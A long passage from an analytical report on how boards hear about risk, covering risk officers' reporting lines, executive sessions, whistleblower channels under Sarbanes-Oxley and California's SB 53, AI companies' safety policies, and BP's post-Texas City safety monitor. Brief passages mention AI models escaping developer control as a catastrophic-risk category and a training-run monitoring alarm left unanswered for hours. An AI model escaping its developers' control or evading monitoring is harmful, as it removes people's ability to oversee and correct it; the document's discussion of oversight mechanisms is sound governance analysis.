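Ten years later, the FCA and PRA called the choice of KPMG "inappropriate even by the standards of the time". The FSA had wanted Moore's formal consent to the choice but never pressed HBOS to get it, though Moore told the FCA and PRA that he had not objected to KPMG at the outset. The two regulators thought the inquiry itself looked comprehensive, and Crosby had complained to KPMG that it "interviewed far too many people for far too long". Moore maintains that the inquiry left out key witnesses.

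The inquiry was also narrower than Moore's criticism of the bank. In a statement defending its handling of the case, the Financial Services Authority (2009) said that KPMG had examined Dawson's fitness, not HBOS's risk controls in general. HBOS settled Moore's unfair dismissal claim in mid-2005 for what he calls substantial damages, under an agreement that barred him from speaking about it. The payment does not show who was right, since a company may settle a claim it expects to win.

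KPMG relied partly on the non-executive directors, telling the FSA that they had been so outspoken in their criticism of Moore that the case against him was largely incontestable. This is hard to reconcile with a message of 30 November 2004, quoted by Moore, in which Hobson referred to "very positive feedback for Paul and the team", though Hobson was only one director and others may have disagreed with him. An officer who challenges colleagues will damage some relationships even if he is tactful, so an inquiry that asks those colleagues what went wrong will have trouble telling whether he was tactless.

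The directors gave their views of Moore to an investigator after Crosby had dismissed him. If they did think so poorly of him, a direct reporting line might not have saved his job, but it could still have obliged them to hear his side before the dismissal.

### What makes a reporting line direct

After Moore left, HBOS's risk function had a stronger formal position. The group risk director sat on the executive committee and reported to the chief executive, but Dawson told the parliamentary commission that the role "was not an authority, it was an influence", with no power of veto. By the end of 2005 the three most senior and best-qualified people in risk had left. Three directors without a background in risk then held the top post within three years, and the FCA and PRA concluded that this had weakened the function's influence.

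Whether a risk or safety officer can safely tell directors something unwelcome depends on several arrangements besides the formal reporting line. Control over appointment and dismissal matters most, because an officer who can lose the job for speaking has a strong reason to keep quiet. Directors can protect the officer only if the chief executive needs their agreement before dismissing the officer.

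Executives can also influence risk staff through pay, appraisal and promotion, though these work more slowly. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson had to succeed as group risk director so that she could "use it as a launch pad for a more senior role", and she moved on after about a year. The parliamentary commission, whose conclusions are reproduced in Bright Law's *Case study*, found that successive group risk directors knew that "their hopes for career progression lay elsewhere in the bank". A risk director who hopes to run a division has little reason to antagonise the current division heads. At Silicon Valley Bank, directors relied on the chief executive to judge the chief risk officer's performance, which gave the chief executive similar influence.

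The chief executive can also decide what the officer works on. Dawson recalled that Crosby had given her two top priorities, the FSA's assessment of the bank and a programme to meet new international capital rules. Both were legitimate, but the FCA and PRA thought such work probably distracted the risk staff from checking the business.

It also matters who reads the officer's report before the directors do. According to the FCA and PRA, Angela Smith, who ran financial and operational risk at HBOS until 2005, described pressure on risk staff to agree their view with the divisions first, so that the non-executives would hear something acceptable. She called the divisional risk committees "very consensual". Checking a draft with the people it criticises is sensible because they may spot mistakes, but if they can also change its conclusions, directors receive a negotiated text and cannot see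 what the officer originally thought. It is better for managers to correct facts and add a written reply while the officer keeps control of the conclusions.

A risk or safety officer needs to be able to reach directors between meetings, but a right of access is of limited use to someone who expects to be punished for using it. HBOS's head of internal audit had unrestricted access to the audit committee's chair but worked for the finance director. PwC warned in 2007 that this reporting line potentially threatened the audit function's independence.

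The director who receives these reports also has to be independent. Moore says the non-executive who chaired the retail division's risk committee admitted to being very friendly with the executive who ran the division.

### What bank regulators require

The Treasury Committee accepted the main point of Moore's proposal, recommending in *Banking Crisis* (2009) that risk management in banks "should report directly to the non-executive members of the board". António Horta-Osório, who ran the bank Abbey, went further in his evidence to the committee. He thought the risk manager should have the final word when risk and commercial managers disagreed.

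The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a bank holding company with at least $100 billion of assets to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee (eCFR, *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies With Total Consolidated Assets*, 2014). The committee must meet and receive a report from the officer at least quarterly, and its chair must be independent of management.

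The Basel Committee, an international group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes principles that national authorities can adopt. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* summarises them, and the committee now keeps its governance guidance in the *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*. The 2015 version is less strict than the American rule about whom the officer reports to, but it gives the officer more protection.

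| Question | Federal Reserve rule | Basel principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the officer report to? | The chief executive and the risk committee | The officer has direct access to the board or its risk committee |
| Who approves appointment and dismissal? | Not specified | The board or its risk committee |
| Who controls pay? | Not specified, but pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk | The board or its risk committee reviews and approves it |
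| What happens after a dismissal? | Not specified | The bank discloses it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor |
| Can the officer meet directors without executives? | Not specified | Yes |
| Who may edit the officer's report? | Not specified | Not specified |

The Federal Reserve's rule apparently allows a chief executive to dismiss a chief risk officer without asking the directors, unless the bank's own policies prevent it. The rule is binding, however, whereas the Basel principles take effect only as far as national supervisors apply them. Enforcement also matters, since Silicon Valley Bank left the post vacant for eight months despite the federal requirement to fill it.

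Moore wanted more protection than either text provides. He proposed that a bank should be able to dismiss the head of a control function only after a full, minuted meeting of the non-executives, at which the officer could reply, and only with the regulator's formal approval. The right of reply would burden banks little and would have addressed the main weakness in his own case. Regulatory approval is more questionable, because it could make a bank reluctant to remove an officer who was bad at the job.

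### Executive sessions and private sessions

In an executive session, directors meet with no management present. In a private session, they hear one officer or outside expert with no other executive in the room. Directors in an executive session can admit that they did not understand a presentation or do not believe it, but they have only each other's knowledge to draw on, while a private session can bring them new information.

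The New York Stock Exchange requires the non-management directors of listed companies to hold regular executive sessions. If some of those directors are not independent, the exchange's commentary recommends that the independent ones also meet alone at least once a year. A separate rule requires the audit committee to hold periodic, separate meetings with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor. The exchange has no equivalent rule for a chief risk officer, a chief engineer or a head of safety, so a manufacturer can comply without its directors ever meeting privately with any of them.

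The exchange also explains in its commentary that executive sessions should be regular to "prevent any negative inference from attaching to the calling of executive sessions". The same reasoning applies to a safety officer's private sessions with the directors. Suppose she has something serious to tell them at one meeting in ten. If she sees them alone only when she asks to, a chief executive who notices the request knows that something is wrong and who has raised it. If she sees them alone at every meeting, the fact that they met gives him no reason to put the chance that she raised something serious above 10%.

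A board can make the conversation routine as well by asking the same questions every time:

1. What worries you most that the board papers leave out or play down?
2. Who read your report before we did, and what did they ask you to change?
3. Since we last met, has anyone overruled you or refused you information or staff?
4. Which decision would you have delayed or stopped if it had been yours to make?

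Specific questions are better than asking whether there is anything else, because the easiest answer to that is no. They also make it harder for an officer to withhold a concern without lying. At Lehman Brothers, a director who asked the third question in early 2007 could have learned that the chief risk officer had wanted a lower risk limit and that senior executives had overruled her on large loans.

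The chair then needs to record what the directors will do about the answers, who will do it and by when, and begin the next session with that list. The note need not attribute every remark to the officer, but the officer should be able to check it. Moore's dispute over the minutes shows that a spoken warning is of little use later if nobody can agree that it was given.

Directors cannot easily check what a risk or safety officer tells them in confidence, because questioning a manager about something only the officer knew reveals who told them. Questioning managers regularly helps, because a request for test records then looks like ordinary oversight. At OpenAI, regular private sessions might have let the independent directors hear the concerns in Ilya Sutskever's memo earlier and one at a time, while there was still time to check them.

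### Evidence from banks

The most direct evidence on reporting lines comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid. They studied 372 American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board rather than the chief executive had better share returns and a higher return on equity than other banks. Most still lost value, so better returns usually meant smaller losses. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly had no relation to performance or were associated with worse results.

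In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength of the whole risk function at 72 listed American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also followed by less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

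Neither study proves that a stronger risk officer made a bank safer. Nobody assigned the reporting lines at random, and a cautious board may both give its risk officer a direct line and avoid dangerous loans. The bank would then do better in a crisis even if the officer never told the directors anything new. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by following the same banks over time, but a board that becomes more cautious may change its risk function and its lending at the same time. Aebi and his co-authors also studied a single crisis, so their result may depend on what went wrong in it.

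Formal measures can also mislead. HBOS would probably have scored higher on parts of Ellul and Yerramilli's index in 2005 than in 2004 because it had created a more senior risk post, but it lost its most experienced risk managers at the same time. Pay and rank may still be good indicators on average, since banks that pay risk managers well usually intend to take their advice.

Nobody appears to have tested private sessions in a comparable way. Companies may disclose that their directors meet without management, but not what the directors hear or what they do about it. A researcher could compare companies that hold private sessions with those that do not, but the boards would again probably differ in other respects. The case for private sessions therefore rests on reasoning and individual cases. The sessions take little time or money, so a board need not wait for better evidence before holding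 them, as long as it does not treat a session in which staff raise no concerns as proof that there are no problems.

### Safety reporting lines at AI companies

AI companies describe their safety reporting lines mainly in their own policies, which they revise often. The versions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 gave directors very different roles.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards for a new model were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying report, and feedback on the report from inside and outside the company with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body that can choose some of the directors. Directors could therefore see objections as well as the conclusion, although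 the material came from the two people who had made the decision.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relied on a Safety Advisory Group of staff appointed by the company's leadership. The group made recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designated made the decisions. The board could reverse those decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee could review them and require reports from the leadership. But the framework described the committee as getting its information from the leadership, not directly from the advisory group, so the committee had no assurance that a report matched what the group had recommended.

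Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so the directors with ultimate responsibility sit on Alphabet's board. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 named internal councils that would review the response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. It did not describe a reporting line from those councils to Alphabet's directors. Alphabet may well have had one, because large companies do not normally set out board procedures in a technical framework.

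None of the three policies appears to have required directors to approve the dismissal of the head of safety. This was the largest gap in all three, judged by the Basel principles.

### The chief executive's authority and managers' candour

Critics of direct lines argue that a company needs one person in charge. If a risk officer can appeal to the board whenever she loses an argument, managers may wait for the outcome before carrying out a decision, and directors may end up running the business. Critics also worry that managers will see the officer as an informant and stop confiding in her, leaving her with less to report to the board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive similarly tells a more independent board less.

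The HBOS case offers some support for the second worry. In an email to Ellis in June 2004, Moore complained that the retail division constantly questioned his team's competence and intentions, and seemed to demand proof "beyond reasonable doubt". The more each side behaved this way, he wrote, the more adversarial and personal the relationship became. But the risk officer at HBOS had no direct reporting line. Managers resented the scrutiny itself, and Moore suffered most of the consequences because he had no protection.

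A direct line to the board can leave directors better informed even if it makes managers less candid with the risk officer. To take invented figures, suppose managers tell her about 80% of serious problems, and half of those reach the board when her reports go through the chief executive. The directors then hear of 40% of serious problems. If a direct line raises the share that reaches them from half to 90%, they are better off as long as managers still tell her about more than 44% of problems (0.40/0.90). If managers tell her about 60%, the board hears of 54%, and if they tell her about 30%, it hears of only 27%. The objection that managers will confide less therefore succeeds only if they become much more secretive or if the chief executive was already passing on nearly everything.

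The dual reporting line in the Federal Reserve's rule is a reasonable answer to the worry about authority. After the crashes, Boeing's head of safety similarly began reporting to both the chief engineer and a board committee. The chief executive or chief engineer still directs the officer's daily work and hears most concerns first. Directors hear them too, but they can ask executives for their reasons and then leave the decision to them. Internal auditors have worked under comparable arrangements for years.

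Reporting to both executives and directors does not remove the conflict when the two want different things. City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports Moore's argument that executives responsible for growth have a conflict of interest when they receive warnings that would slow it. An officer with two bosses will probably listen more to the one she sees every day, particularly if he also decides her pay. The directors need some of the same influence over her, so control over pay and dismissal matters more than a second line on the organisation chart.

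## Whistleblower channels that reach the board

A board whistleblower channel lets an employee's concern reach directors without the consent of the managers it concerns. Congress required such channels for accounting concerns in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes the audit committees of listed American companies set up procedures for complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters" (quoted in Journal of Accountancy, 2010). Employees must be able to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. Anyone who has seen a problem can use a whistleblower channel, so directors can learn of problems that a risk officer who reports directly to them has not heard about.

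The act does not cover engineering or AI safety. An engineer's concern that one faulty sensor could crash an aircraft is not an accounting complaint, so a company can comply fully with section 301 without giving her a way to reach the board. Many companies accept other complaints on the same hotline, but section 301 does not require them to.

Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) pointed out that neither the act nor the rules under it specified what the committee should do after receiving a complaint. Lehman's audit committee knew of Matthew Lee's letter but left the inquiry to the auditor whose work Lee was questioning.

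### Who may report under California's AI law

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53), a law adopted in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only large frontier developer in January 2026, judging by public information. The number has probably grown, since the industry's computing power and revenue are rising quickly.

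The law protects employees who report a danger to certain people, and separately requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process.

| Question | Protected disclosure | Anonymous internal process |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies does it bind? | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Who receives the report? | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company |
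| What must the employee believe? | She must have reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or violation | She must believe it in good faith |
| What must the company do next? | Not specified | Update her every month and share the report with officers and directors every quarter |

Both provisions apply to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that causes injury or loss. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophes. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. An older California law still protects employees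 outside this group if they report a violation of law.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the law does not protect them. But AI companies often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The law would probably not have protected Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 from outside OpenAI and took his worries to a director.

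The list of people who may receive a protected disclosure doesn't mention directors. An employee who phones a director could argue that the director has authority over her, but her protection would depend on a court agreeing.

### What counts as a danger

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

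- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

This test is hard to meet for someone who has seen only a strange result in the laboratory. The engineer whose sensor gave a false reading in 3 of 400 runs could say that the fault might injure someone, but not how many people it would injure or whether they would all be hurt in one incident. An AI researcher is often in a worse position, because nobody has seen the accident she fears. The Institute for Law & AI expects the threshold to discourage reports and notes that New York protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person.

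A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, and such a report doesn't require a minimum number of victims. The rules require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, avoid materially misleading statements about it, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A researcher who can't prove that a model is dangerous may therefore be able to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Employees have less to report when the framework makes few specific promises.

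### When directors hear about it

The internal process must let a covered employee report anonymously, and the company must give that employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also notify covered employees of their rights, either by a permanent notice in the workplace or in writing at least once a year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticises the law overall but welcomes its emphasis on telling employees about their rights.

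The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that arrives early in a quarter could take nearly three months to reach them, and its author should have received two or three updates by then. The two 737 MAX crashes were 132 days apart. Quarterly sharing is frequent enough for a board to notice recurring problems, but urgent concerns need to reach the board sooner.

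The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly updates the most important feature of the process, but it overstates their effect when it writes that they ensure the board has "an accurate overview" of employees' concerns. SB 53 is most naturally read to mean that directors receive the reports themselves, but it does not expressly rule out a summary or specify who prepares the material. Sarbanes-Oxley puts the audit committee in charge of the complaint procedure, whereas SB 53 lets the company run the process and show directors the results.

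If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share the report with officers and directors does not cover that person. A complaint about the chief executive must still go to the other directors, but as worded, the exception does not forbid anyone from showing it to him. The exception also applies only if the employee accuses someone. If a researcher reports that a model is unsafe but blames nobody, the executive who wants to release it still receives her report.

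Enforcement of the duties owed to whistleblowers is weak. A large developer that breaks the transparency rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the Institute for Law & AI puts the limit for whistleblower violations at $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and once she shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. That may deter retaliation, but it does little to make a company show reports to directors, because an employee usually can't tell whether the directors have seen hers.

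The two standards of belief also leave a gap. An employee may use the anonymous process in good faith but without reasonable cause for her fear. If someone then identifies and punishes her, this part of the law gives her no claim.

Little evidence is available on how companies complied in 2026. The Attorney General must publish anonymised annual totals of employees' reports to the state, but only from January 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. No large developer appears to have published how many internal reports it received or what its directors did about them. The closest thing to a compliance review is *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers. AIWI called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, but it had few published policies to compare and had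 advised OpenAI on the revision. Because a good policy may not work in practice, AIWI's scale for rating companies' openness includes whether they publish results, such as how satisfied whistleblowers are and whether anyone retaliated.

### The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, when Sam Altman rejoined the board, and introduced it the following month as the Integrity Line. Under the current Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January, staff and contractors can report any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers or society. This scope is much broader than that of SB 53. The hotline also lets the company exchange messages with someone who stays anonymous.

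The Compliance team, which is part of management, reads these reports first. It consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". The policy states that this review is not a formal investigation.

OpenAI reasonably explains this approach by saying that safety questions are complicated and often subject to honest disagreement. A compliance officer is in no position to overrule researchers on whether a model is safe. But if the experts she consults took part in the disputed decision, they are likely to say that the right people made it, and the directors may never learn that anyone objected.

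OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more strictly than reports of safety concerns. It assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, aims to update the employee within 30 days, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious. The policy lists failure to comply with the company's safety framework as a safety concern, but an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. Someone usually has to investigate a breach to learn whether it was intentional, so a report of misconduct may be classified as a safety concern and miss out on the investigation that would have shown intent. Whoever classifies the report has power similar to that of Boeing's Safety Review Board, which decided which problems counted as a "Safety Issue".

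The main text of OpenAI's policy does not mention the quarterly report to directors or the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both under another procedure. OpenAI does tell staff that they can report violations of SB 53 to the Attorney General without informing the company.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. AIWI reviewed the published policy and noted that it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not yet public. Outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use the policy,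 which would give them a route that SB 53 does not.

Under the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, and reports about his own conduct were to go to one or more directors.

| Question | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What can people report? | Any safety concern, or misconduct | Through the anonymous channel, breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
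| Who reads a report first? | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What do directors receive? | Safety concerns that Compliance chooses to escalate | Updates on substantial cases and trends |
| What if the report is about the first reader? | OpenAI checks for conflicts in misconduct cases | One or more directors receive it |

Neither company promised that directors would normally read an employee's own words. Anthropic's arrangement gave the board a more regular account, but the officer who wrote it also helped decide whether a model's safeguards were adequate. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the first person to read an employee's report has less of a stake in that decision but more discretion over whether directors hear anything.

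### What hotline data can and cannot show

A board still has to interpret the number of reports it receives. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and now provides Anthropic's anonymous channel. The data cover some 15 years, according to JD Supra's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*.

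The two accounting professors compared how actively employees used the system, including how many reported and how much information they gave, with what happened to the company. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, writes that companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Companies with more active systems were also typically older and more profitable, according to NAVEX's *Research*, the professors' article for managers.

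In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch concluded that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems, and the data support this. They also wrote that more reports indicate an effort by management to get ahead of problems, which is plausible but harder to establish. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the reports may not have prevented any lawsuits.

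The study has further limits for a board that oversees technical risk. The largest share of the reports concerned human resources, and lawsuits and fines are a poor measure of whether an aircraft or an AI model is safe. All the companies had bought a hotline from the same vendor, so the results may not apply to companies without one.

A low number of reports can mean that employees see few problems or that they are unwilling to report the ones they see. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives the belief that reporting is futile as one reason employees stay silent. Some executives told Stubben and Welch that their goal was to have no reports, which a company can achieve by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

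Directors can roughly judge which explanation applies by checking how many of the problems found by other means had already been reported to the hotline. Suppose two companies each receive 12 hotline reports in a year, each about a different safety problem, and both companies then have outsiders inspect their work.

| Company | Problems reported | Problems inspectors found | Found by both | Estimated total |
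|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 4 | 12 × 5 / 4 = 15 |
| B | 12 | 40 | 4 | 12 × 40 / 4 = 120 |

At company A, employees had already reported four-fifths of the problems inspectors found, so the hotline probably catches most problems. At company B, employees had reported only a tenth, which suggests that about 108 of 120 problems never reached the hotline. The method assumes that inspectors are no more likely to find a reported problem than an unreported one. If employees and inspectors both tend to find the obvious problems, the true total is higher than the estimate. The estimate is only approximate with such small numbers, but directors can learn far more from it than from the 12 reports alone. It would also help them interpret a fall in reports, such as the one Boeing's directors saw in the Speak Up program before the door plug accident.

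### Sorting reports without giving managers a veto

Someone has to sort the reports, since directors can't investigate every complaint about a rude supervisor, but whoever sorts them can also keep them from reaching the board. A board can separate these powers by letting staff rank reports, comment on them and propose closing them, while requiring that every safety report still go to a committee of non-executive directors in its original words. Managers can add a reply, but they can't delay the report while they prepare it.

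The amount of reading is manageable. Suppose a company receives 600 reports a year, and 60 of them are two-page reports about safety. The committee would have to read 120 pages a year, less than many boards receive for one meeting.

Staff will also put some reports in the wrong category. In 2018 an employee relations director described a letter about production pressure at Boeing as mainly a request about pay. A director can check the sorting without much work by reading a random sample of the reports classed as routine. If 10 of those 540 reports are serious, reading 50 gives about a 62% chance of finding at least one.

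### Protecting someone on a small team

A manager can often work out who wrote a technical report from its content, even if software hides the name. If only six people saw a test result, a report that mentions it must have come from one of the six or someone they told. If the report also describes a conversation between two of them, those two become the main suspects, and the writing style may show which one wrote it.

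Directors need to read a concern in its original wording, but the details that let them judge it often identify its author. They can read the full text and give managers only what they need to investigate, after the author has checked that version. SB 53 makes it harder to limit what managers see, because the company must share reports with its officers as well as its directors, excluding only those whom the employee accuses.

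Anonymity also makes it harder for the company to investigate, because it may have no way to ask the whistleblower questions. A hotline that carries messages both ways, such as OpenAI's, largely solves this. An employee who trusts one director may prefer to give that director her name and remain anonymous to everyone else.

### Handling second-hand claims

Many reports will come from people who heard about a problem from a colleague. In NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, Welch writes that such reports are more valuable and credible than people used to think. They can be especially useful on a small team, since a colleague elsewhere in the company may be able to raise a concern without exposing the person who saw the problem.

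But someone still has to check the claims in a report, which Ilya Sutskever had not done for much of his memo about Altman. A reporting form can help if it has fields for what the author saw herself, who else saw it, and which document or log would confirm it. An investigator can then start with that record, which is usually more reliable than memory and does not reveal who pointed to it. Authors should be able to leave these fields blank, because a junior employee may know that something is wrong without knowing where the records are.

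Some executives object to strong whistleblower channels because they fear that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer considers these fears legitimate. They apply more to disclosure outside the company than to a board channel, which keeps the information inside. A well-run channel may reduce leaks by giving worried employees somewhere else to go.

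### Why staff went public in autumn 2026

Several people left AI companies in September and October 2026 amid public arguments about safety. They have said little publicly about the companies' internal channels, so their departures may not mean that those channels failed.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, puts the audience for his posts at 100 million. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race,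 you have to cut corners," he told Mills. The interview mentions no attempt to raise this concern internally.

A hotline would have done little to address Coxon's concern as he described it. He wanted to change what the public believed, and a report to directors would not have done that. He was not accusing anyone of breaking a rule or hiding a test result, and Anthropic's directors almost certainly knew that the company was in a race.

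David Robinson's case is closer to what a board channel is for. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model releases, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In early October he resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures". Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

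Press accounts of the essay do not describe a report to the Integrity Line or to directors. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn paraphrases Robinson as saying that staff were too busy sprinting to consider major changes, and that pressure for safety had to come from outside. Someone who believes that has a reason to go public even if the hotline works. The same account reports that Paul Christiano, who had joined the board's Safety and Security Committee in September, had warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future, so at least one director already shared Robinson's general worry.

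According to Wallstreetcn, the essay also contained a more specific complaint, that nobody stopped a training run until two and a half hours after a monitoring system raised an alarm about the model. A board channel is well suited to a claim like this because directors could check the logs for when the alarm sounded and when someone acted, then ask why the delay occurred and whether it could happen again. A complaint about culture is harder to settle, and OpenAI's review process, which is used to check whether the right people made a particular decision, is not designed for it.

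At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In a statement that 凤凰网 reproduces, the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and handled it outside established procedures. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that the company needed to explain what kind of information could justify dismissal, though he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report on Robinson's resignation did not link it to these dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the three had first raised a concern internally, so outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for trying to warn someone.

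When a member of the safety staff is dismissed, the remaining employees may not know whether that person had used a protected channel, and some may decide that silence is safer. The board could reduce this uncertainty by having a non-executive director review every such dismissal and confirm to employees whether the person had used one. OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation but treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and SB 53 protects reports to authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press. An employee who wants to warn the public therefore has good reason to resign first.

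A director could also offer to interview every member of the safety staff who leaves. Departing staff have less to fear from their managers and can say whether they used the internal channels and, if not, why. Some will still be cautious because they own shares or need a reference. But the interviews would take a few hours a year, and directors might hear a specific complaint before it appears in the press.

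## Independent technical briefings, at BP and at AI companies

In an independent technical briefing, outside experts explain a technical risk to a board, and management does not edit what they say. Directors can learn this way about a danger that no employee has noticed, which they cannot do through a hotline. The oil company BP tried a long-running version after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170 on 23 March 2005.

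That August the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents for the US government, urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel to examine the company's safety culture and its oversight of its American refineries. BP agreed to pay for the panel and to give it broad access to documents, sites and staff. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it.

### The refinery expert

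The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge both, but a refinery with few injuries can still have corroded pipes. BP also combined the refineries' figures as it passed them up the company, so formal reports at the refining division level no longer showed each site separately. The panel concluded that top executives either had not received evidence of problems at particular refineries or had not responded to it effectively.

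The CSB noted that the panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion. One of its ten recommendations, described in Chemical Processing, was that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually on BP's progress.

In 2007 BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips and a member of the panel, to review its safety systems. PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* reports that he answered to the chair of the board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee, which would publish a report. His findings could therefore reach non-executive directors without going through the chief executive.

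Wilson's task was to assess how far BP had carried out the panel's recommendations. He visited the refineries, and because he had served on the panel, he did not need management to explain what had gone wrong there. But he had also helped write the recommendations, so he may have been less likely than a newcomer to ask whether they were the right ones.

His annual reports generally described progress and a good deal of unfinished work. In October 2009, more than two years into his term, the federal workplace safety regulator proposed a fine of about $87 million, largely because it believed BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as promised after the explosion. BP disputed this, and later paid $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards. A company can make progress on a panel's recommendations and still miss a regulator's deadlines, so a director who wanted to know whether Texas City was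 safe needed both assessments.

### What it could have shown about drilling

On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died. Wilson had been in his post for nearly three years, but his remit did not cover drilling.

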